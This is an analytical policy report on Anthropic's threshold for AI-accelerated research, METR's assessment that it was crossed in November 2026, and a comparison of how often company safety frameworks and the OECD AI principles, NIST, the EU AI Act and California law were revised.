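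In May, METR (2026) had already reviewed the section on this risk in Anthropic's February risk report, and it also published an updated review in which it anticipated changes to the report.

Under version 2.2 (2025), this kind of uncertainty would have triggered safeguards, as it did for Claude Opus 4. Under version 3.4 (2026), Anthropic has to "determine" that it has met the threshold, so it may wait if it considers a crossing plausible but unproven. In August, this difference in the burden of proof mattered more than the exact definition of "double".

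### How METR measured the acceleration

METR also published a broader study on 5 November. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic gave METR internal data between mid-August and late October and let it interview staff. The data covered the main stages of training, the computation used in each, test scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future one. METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free access to their models.

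METR focused on whether Anthropic's models were improving faster and how much of the increase was due to AI. Most of the staff involved judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the pace between March 2024 and October 2025. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.) METR thought AI probably caused most of the acceleration and found no bottleneck that would stop it from continuing.

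The main published measure is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Mowshowitz reports that adding recent unreleased models to it raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Someone looking only at released models could reasonably conclude that there was one jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. Outsiders therefore can't check this threshold by testing products they can buy, as they often can for biological or cyber abilities.

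The result surprised several researchers who follow the subject closely. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. About six weeks before METR published, Anthropic had estimated a factor of at least 1.5 in the document accompanying Claude Opus 5.5.

METR's researchers explain in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic could redact anything not already public, and that it removed most of the evidence they found most informative from the public version. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI ...". METR could share its overall conclusions freely and disclose where they depended on redacted material. In the report, METR lists the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

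Anthropic's reason for the redactions is hard to dismiss, because a detailed account of how a company doubled its rate of progress might help others do the same, which is the outcome the threshold is supposed to warn about. But the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment, and METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the study at all, and suggests that Congress demand the full version.

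### From "may imminently meet" to "has met"

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while METR did this work. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American companies file before such a sale, is dated 26 October. In the first week of November, Cotra quoted the company as telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI. By 10 November, according to the Swedish report by Techkoll, the wording had changed to "has met".

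Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted evidence, had concluded on 6 November that Anthropic was already over the threshold. The published findings match the policy's conditions fairly well. Progress was roughly twice as fast as in a recent period, AI was probably the main reason, and METR saw nothing that would prevent further acceleration. The match is weakest on the size of the increase, because with a range of 1.3 to 3 the true figure could easily be 1.6, which would not be enough on its own.

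The policy covers a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects, so the company can meet the threshold based on forecasts for its next models, before measured progress has doubled. Counting forecasts makes sense for an early warning, but it means that whether the threshold is met can depend on predictions by Anthropic's managers, which outsiders can check even less easily than their measurements.

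METR published its study only days before the new wording appeared, but the study may not have caused the change, since Anthropic had already told investors that the threshold might soon be crossed. The filing itself may have influenced the wording as much as the study did. Investors can sue over misleading statements in a registration document, so Anthropic had a legal reason to be accurate about the threshold, which its voluntary policy had never given it.

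### What the crossing changed in practice

Under the 2025 policy, dramatic acceleration would have required at least ASL-4 security. Crossing the threshold in November 2026 triggered no specific security requirement, because Anthropic had moved that standard into its recommendations for the industry. Much of what the company planned for this threshold was already under way. By 2 April, seven months before the crossing, it had launched the ambitious security research projects listed in its plan.

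The clearest new duty is the outside review that becomes compulsory past this threshold if the public version of a risk report omits important information. The policy sets these terms:

- The reviewer receives the report within a week of the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, with redactions only for legal reasons.
- Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days.
- The reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the Trust must approve the choice.
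- The reviewer comments on the quality of the analysis and on whether the public redactions are reasonable.

METR's earlier reviews were voluntary for Anthropic, but the company can no longer skip this step without breaking or changing its policy. The next risk report is due by about mid-February 2027, six months after the last. The condition on redactions will probably apply, given how much METR's study left out. If the crossing also involves an internal model significantly riskier than those Anthropic has already analysed in public, the company must publish a separate analysis within 30 days of reaching that conclusion, by about 10 December at the latest.

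Crossing the threshold can also lead to a compulsory delay, but only if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all its relevant rivals have strong safeguards and its own are weaker.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities.

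There is little sign that the threshold compelled either measure, although the announcement came less than three weeks after the crossing and the 14-day wait directly limits the use of AI to improve AI. Amodei gave security and alignment as the reasons for the delay and said that no incident had prompted it. He had also called for slower progress on 12 September, two months before the filing changed. Since April, the policy has explicitly allowed Anthropic to pause even when its rules don't require it to, and the delay looks like a use of that freedom. The findings on acceleration may well have influenced the decision, but a company with the same findings and no threshold could have made the same decision.

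### Was the threshold refined or too vague to bind?

There is a good case that Anthropic refined the threshold into one that could be applied. The early versions left basic questions open, such as whether to count researchers' productivity or the resulting progress, and whether AI had to be the cause. Anthropic answered them within about four months, partly because readers pointed out the ambiguities. By November, METR could test the company's claim against the definition, Cotra could apply it using only published findings, and Anthropic reached the same conclusion a few days later. That would have been very difficult with the 2024 wording, because the threshold itself didn't specify how large a "dramatic acceleration" had to be.

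However, the definition was still loose enough in August that Anthropic could publicly deny having reached a factor of two while privately considering it plausible that it had. Anthropic chose the baseline, held the data, decided how much of it outsiders could publish, and made the final determination. It had also made the threshold harder to meet in July. A critic could say that, with so much room for judgment, Anthropic would find the threshold crossed only when it was ready to admit it.

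However, vagueness explains only part of why the threshold did so little to restrain Anthropic. A factor of two is precise, but it was hard to measure, much as Anthropic had been unable to measure the sixfold safety buffer in its first policy. Under the 2025 rules, this difficulty would have favoured caution, because Anthropic had to act unless it could rule out that the threshold had been crossed. In February 2026, the company dropped that rule and the security requirement attached to the threshold. It didn't finish defining the threshold until July.

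Anthropic might not have paused even if it had kept the 2025 policy. It never specified what ASL-4 security involved, and the policy had an escape clause that applied if rivals were careless. But the company would have had to invoke that clause openly and acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own. In November 2026 it could instead tell investors it had crossed the threshold and continue under its existing plans.

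## The two revision records counted and compared

Anthropic has revised its policy eight times. It added a threshold for automated AI research in the first revision and reworded it in four of the other seven. The OECD has revised its AI principles twice, over a period more than twice as long. Property lists seem to need far fewer revisions than capability thresholds, but the size of the gap depends heavily on what counts as a revision.

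### Every version and its date

The dates below come from the changelog in Anthropic's policy, Google DeepMind's published list of versions, the OECD's history of its principles, and OpenAI's two publication dates. The last column applies the test of conduct, comparing what conduct would violate the old text with what would violate the new one.

| Version | Date | Days since the previous version | What the revision did |
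|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, original | 22 May 2019 | – | – |
| OECD, new definition | 8 November 2023 | 1,631 | clarified |
| OECD, full revision | 3 May 2024 | 177 | extended, weakened |
| Anthropic 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | – | – |
| Anthropic 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | 392 | extended, weakened |
| Anthropic 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | 167 | extended, removed |
| Anthropic 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | 44 | weakened |
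| Anthropic 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | 286 | extended, removed, weakened |
| Anthropic 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | 37 | clarified |
| Anthropic 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | 27 | extended |
| Anthropic 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | 27 | extended, weakened |
| Anthropic 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | 43 | extended, weakened |
| OpenAI, beta | 18 December 2023 | – | – |
| OpenAI, second version | 15 April 2025 | 484 | extended, removed, weakened |
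| Google DeepMind 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | – | – |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | 263 | extended |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | 230 | extended |
| Google DeepMind 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | 207 | extended, weakened |

Anthropic's eight intervals total 1,023 days, or about 128 days per revision. Google DeepMind's three total 700 days, or about 233 each. The OECD's two total 1,808 days, or 904 each, although neither interval was close to that average. OpenAI has only one completed interval.

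These averages leave out the time since the latest revision. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, checked Anthropic's policy page in mid-November, when version 3.4 was about four months old, and found nothing newer than the August risk report. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* applies the 2025 framework to a new model on 1 September 2026, 504 days after that framework appeared, which is already longer than the first interval. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, had reported two weeks earlier that a replacement was on the way.

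Anthropic's average also describes its revisions poorly because they were unevenly spaced. The company published five versions in the 134 days between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and half of the intervals between its versions were 43 days or less. If only whole-number versions count, it revised its policy twice in 889 days, or about once every 445 days, which is close to OpenAI's pace.

### What the counts leave out

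The difficulty of getting 47 adherents to agree partly explains the OECD's long intervals between revisions, but the OECD can move quickly once it has a text. Its committee approved the new definition on 16 October 2023, and its Council adopted it 23 days later. The full revision came 19 days before the principles' fifth anniversary because the 2019 text required the committee to report after five years. The revision dates therefore reflect the OECD's calendar more than when the wording stopped being adequate.

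Singapore revised its framework for agents after 118 days, slightly less than Anthropic's average interval between revisions. One ministry controlled Singapore's text, as one board controls Anthropic's. Who controls a text seems to affect how soon it is revised at least as much as whether it uses capability thresholds or lists of properties.

Annexes distort the comparison further, because a simple count of revisions leaves them out. NIST has not yet finished revising its 2023 framework, so the count makes the framework look as if it has needed no changes, even though NIST added the Generative AI Profile 547 days after publishing it.

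Companies use side documents in the same way, and Anthropic has done so more since February. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap included a goal to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that would match everything its bug bounty participants could find. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company built an automated system and compared it with bounties it ran on its biological weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September 2026. It declared the goal complete on 6 October, almost three months early, and took it off the Roadmap on 19 October. Anthropic's plan for the automated research threshold includes much the same goal, so the company changed what it still had to do at that threshold without issuing a new version of the policy.

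The Roadmap now has other deadlines. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by 15 December on government support for outside evaluators who work inside AI companies. By 15 January it plans either to release a framework on the pace of AI development or to explain why it hasn't. The delay to its next training run is also outside the policy. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes such measures as voluntary first steps that the company hopes "to formalize over time". Any of these could matter more than version 3.2 of the policy, which mainly let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

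### How long each new kind of AI went unaddressed

Coverage lag partly avoids these problems, because it counts annexes and ignores revisions that had nothing to do with a new kind of system.

| New kind of AI and its public arrival | Company thresholds | Property lists and related law |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots: ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | Anthropic's first policy, 293 days; OpenAI's, 383 days | OECD definition, 343 days; full OECD revision, 520 days; EU AI Act, 561 days; NIST's Profile, 604 days |
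| Reasoning models: o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | OpenAI's second version, 215 days | no revision of the OECD's principles or NIST's main framework since |
| Agents: OpenAI's Operator, 23 January 2025 | 0 days, because companies had covered autonomy in 2023 | Singapore's framework, 364 days |

For chatbots, Anthropic was only 50 days ahead of the OECD. The OECD had less to do, since it had to change only a few phrases of an old document while Anthropic had to invent a new kind. But Anthropic didn't need anyone else's agreement, as the OECD did.

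Reasoning models prompted few explicit revisions in either record, and Anthropic's changelog never mentions them. For most texts this is not a fault, because neither a weapons threshold nor a duty to be safe depends on how long a model reasons. The omission matters more in the compute thresholds of California and New York, which legislators adopted after o1-preview was released.

Agents have no obvious starting date. Operator, which could use a web browser on a user's behalf, is a reasonable choice, but Anthropic had already let Claude operate a computer in October 2024. Counting from then would raise Singapore's lag to 457 days. It would not change the companies' result. They were worried about systems they hoped to build, so Anthropic's first policy already covered models that could copy themselves and keep themselves running, and OpenAI's beta framework had a category for model autonomy.

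The three companies were less prepared for groups of agents. When Singapore discussed the risks of interacting agents in May 2026, the companies' thresholds still described the ability or position of a single model. The companies were ahead again on automated AI research. Anthropic set a threshold for it in October 2024, while the OECD's principles still contain nothing specific on it.

### Sorting the revisions by cause

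Most of the 14 revisions had several causes, so each appears below under the one that best explains its main changes.

| Main cause | Company policies | OECD |
|---|---|---|
| AI itself had changed | OpenAI's second version | new definition; full revision |
| The company had trouble applying its own rules, or readers found them unclear | Anthropic 2.0, 3.1, 3.4 | none |
| The company had changed its view of a danger | Anthropic 2.1, 2.2, 3.3; Google DeepMind 2.0, 3.0, 3.1 | none |
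| Competition and politics | Anthropic 3.0 | none |
| Oversight inside the company | Anthropic 3.2 | none |

Changes in technology were the main cause of both OECD revisions but of only one in twelve company revisions, which is close to the reverse of what people usually expect. Companies revised their thresholds often, mostly because they had learned something about their own rules or changed their minds about a danger. Governments rarely revised their list, and did so largely because generative AI had exposed gaps in it.

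Several of these placements are open to dispute:

- **OpenAI's second version** counts as technological because reasoning models changed how often the company needed to test. Its decision to drop persuasion had nothing to do with that.
- **Anthropic 2.0 and 3.0** both had technical causes as well. Better tests had replaced the old ones by 2024, and by 2026 the company's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge. Adding these two would make the companies' total three in twelve.
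- **Anthropic 3.1 and 3.4** dealt with ambiguities that mattered only because models were approaching the threshold. Someone who blames AI progress for that could make it five in twelve.
- **Google DeepMind 3.0** added manipulation two months after the EU's Code of Practice did, so the law may have been the real cause.
- **The OECD's revisions** took their content from technology but much of their timing from other lawmakers' negotiations and the five-year review.

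Two OECD revisions are also too few to support a percentage. NIST will probably be the next to revise a major property list, and its main reason is a political instruction.

Of the twelve company revisions, ten extended the text in some way and eight removed or weakened something. Seven did both, as did the OECD's full revision, so a single label such as "stricter" or "looser" would misdescribe most of the revisions.

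Companies' own descriptions of their revisions can't reliably replace this test. Anthropic wrote on its web page that neither of its two updates in version 3.1 significantly changed the policy's substance, but in the policy's changelog it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the research threshold. The first table counts version 3.1 as a clarification, though readers who had understood the old wording differently could fairly call it a weakening.

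### Who has to approve a change

| Text | Who can change it | When someone must review it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | its board, after consulting the Trust | no fixed date |
| OECD AI Principles | the OECD's Council, on a committee's proposal | within five years of the last revision, then at least every ten |
| The EU's compute figure | the European Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | when technology makes it necessary |
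| Frameworks required by California | the company | at least once a year |
| California's compute figure | the state legislature | yearly advice from a state agency, starting by 1 January 2027 |

Anthropic promises to publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect and to record the differences. It doesn't promise advance notice, so the public may not see a change until that day. An OECD revision takes far more negotiation, but adherents know in advance that a review is due.

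The EU's procedure is the one that best fits what theorists of technology law recommend. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the Commission can change the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP as algorithms and hardware improve. Parliament and the member states then have three months to object, extendable by another three, so the process is much faster than amending the Act. But by December 2026 the Commission had not changed the figure, even though over the previous two years the same amount of computation had come to produce far more capable models.

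California's legislators kept the power to change their own figure, but a large developer that makes a material change to its legally required framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. For Anthropic, this rule covers only its separate compliance document. Its promise to record changes to its voluntary policy is self-imposed.

### Learning or moving the goalposts?

Anthropic says it always intended its policy to be a "living document". The argument for this is that nobody in 2023 knew how to measure dangerous abilities, so a company that refused to revise its first attempt would have kept a buffer nobody could calculate and tests its own staff had improved on. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI agree that it is good for Anthropic to keep revising. They don't expect today's frameworks to remain suitable as risks grow, and they warn the industry against settling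 on one approach too early.

Others see promises that last only until they become inconvenient. GovAI describes people who lost trust in Anthropic's remaining commitments after version 3.0. Even Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and defends it, said its biggest change was the move away from an implied promise to pause.

The timing of several changes supports the critics. Anthropic relaxed its ASL-3 security standard eight days before releasing the first model that required it. It dropped the entry-level researcher threshold two weeks after finding it hard to show that a model was below that threshold, and it made the remaining research threshold harder to cross a week before the date its next assessment covered. While a model called Astra was approaching the highest cyber threshold, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical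 capabilities* cites the Hugging Face incident and early evidence about Astra as signs of growing risk.

Timing alone can't show whether Anthropic was only correcting mistakes, because people tend to notice a rule's flaws when they are about to apply it. The direction of the changes is stronger evidence. All three of those revisions made Anthropic's obligations lighter, at least in the part that was about to apply. If the company had only been correcting mistakes, one would expect some of the revisions to make the obligations stricter.

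The companies' later decisions support the defenders. On 1 September, two weeks after announcing the rewrite, OpenAI decided that Astra met the Critical threshold under the existing text. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level, and the company set out stronger safeguards for its release. Anthropic declared its research threshold met on 10 November, 125 days after making it harder to cross. Neither company used its revision to avoid admitting that a model or a trend had reached a threshold, though Anthropic's revision may have delayed the admission by a few months. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed this early-warning threshold by 15 July.

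The evidence so far suggests that the companies have been fairly willing to admit that their models have crossed thresholds, but much less willing to keep burdensome requirements attached to those thresholds, such as the security standard that once came with Anthropic's research threshold.

Existing comparisons can't do much more to show whether a revised threshold is a real correction or merely a convenient one. GovAI examines one rewrite at one company in detail. METR compares twelve companies' policies as they stood in December 2025, but doesn't follow each policy through its versions. Companies could make this easier to judge by assessing the next model under both the old and new wording whenever they change a threshold, and publishing both results.

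### Are the two kinds of text becoming alike?

The claim that capability thresholds are turning into general standards that companies satisfy by argument is about half right, but the idea that property lists are turning into specific rules is mostly wrong.

Companies rely more on argument than they did in 2023. Anthropic replaced its higher tiers of safeguards with a request for "a strong argument", Google DeepMind asks for safety cases, and OpenAI lets a panel weigh all the evidence. In a passage METR quotes, Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds because they offer "important flexibility" while risk assessment is still developing. But METR notes that xAI and Magic, a smaller developer, emphasise numerical benchmarks much more than most others.

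Even the finding that a threshold has been crossed can now be based on argument. Zinner compared three versions of Anthropic's share-sale filing and found that the company based its November decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true, because the earlier one was about a single model and the decision was about a trend. But outsiders can't check the decision, because Anthropic kept its forecasts for future models out of METR's public assessment. The filing doesn't identify the models or give dates for the expected acceleration.

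The dispute over July shows that applying the definition still requires a lot of judgment. METR considered a crossing plausible, yet Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not happened. These researchers had far more evidence than the public and still could only judge how likely it was. Measuring progress is at least as difficult here as interpreting the wording, which Diver would have said lacked transparency.

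Meanwhile, the descriptions of the dangers have often become more exact. Anthropic now specifies which scarce experts a model would have to replace to cross the threshold for new weapons, and it defines a doubling of progress with a worked example. Its thresholds have become more like rules in how they describe dangers, but more like standards in how the company shows that a model has crossed one and chooses safeguards. Anthropic doesn't regard the shift toward standards as permanent, and it hopes its recommendations to the industry will become "increasingly specific over time".

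Property lists have changed much less. The OECD's clause on overriding dangerous systems gives no deadline, method or level of risk, and its 2024 revision loosened the duty to explain results. Governments put their specific requirements in NIST's Profile, Singapore's checkpoints for agents and the EU AI Act instead. A company can follow one of those documents closely while paying little attention to the list that inspired it.

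Anthropic keeps its policy fairly general and puts many details in its Roadmap, risk reports and compliance documents, much as governments keep principles general and put details in annexes and laws. But a regulator or a court can decide whether a company has met the general requirements of the EU AI Act, whereas Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether the company has met those of its own policy.
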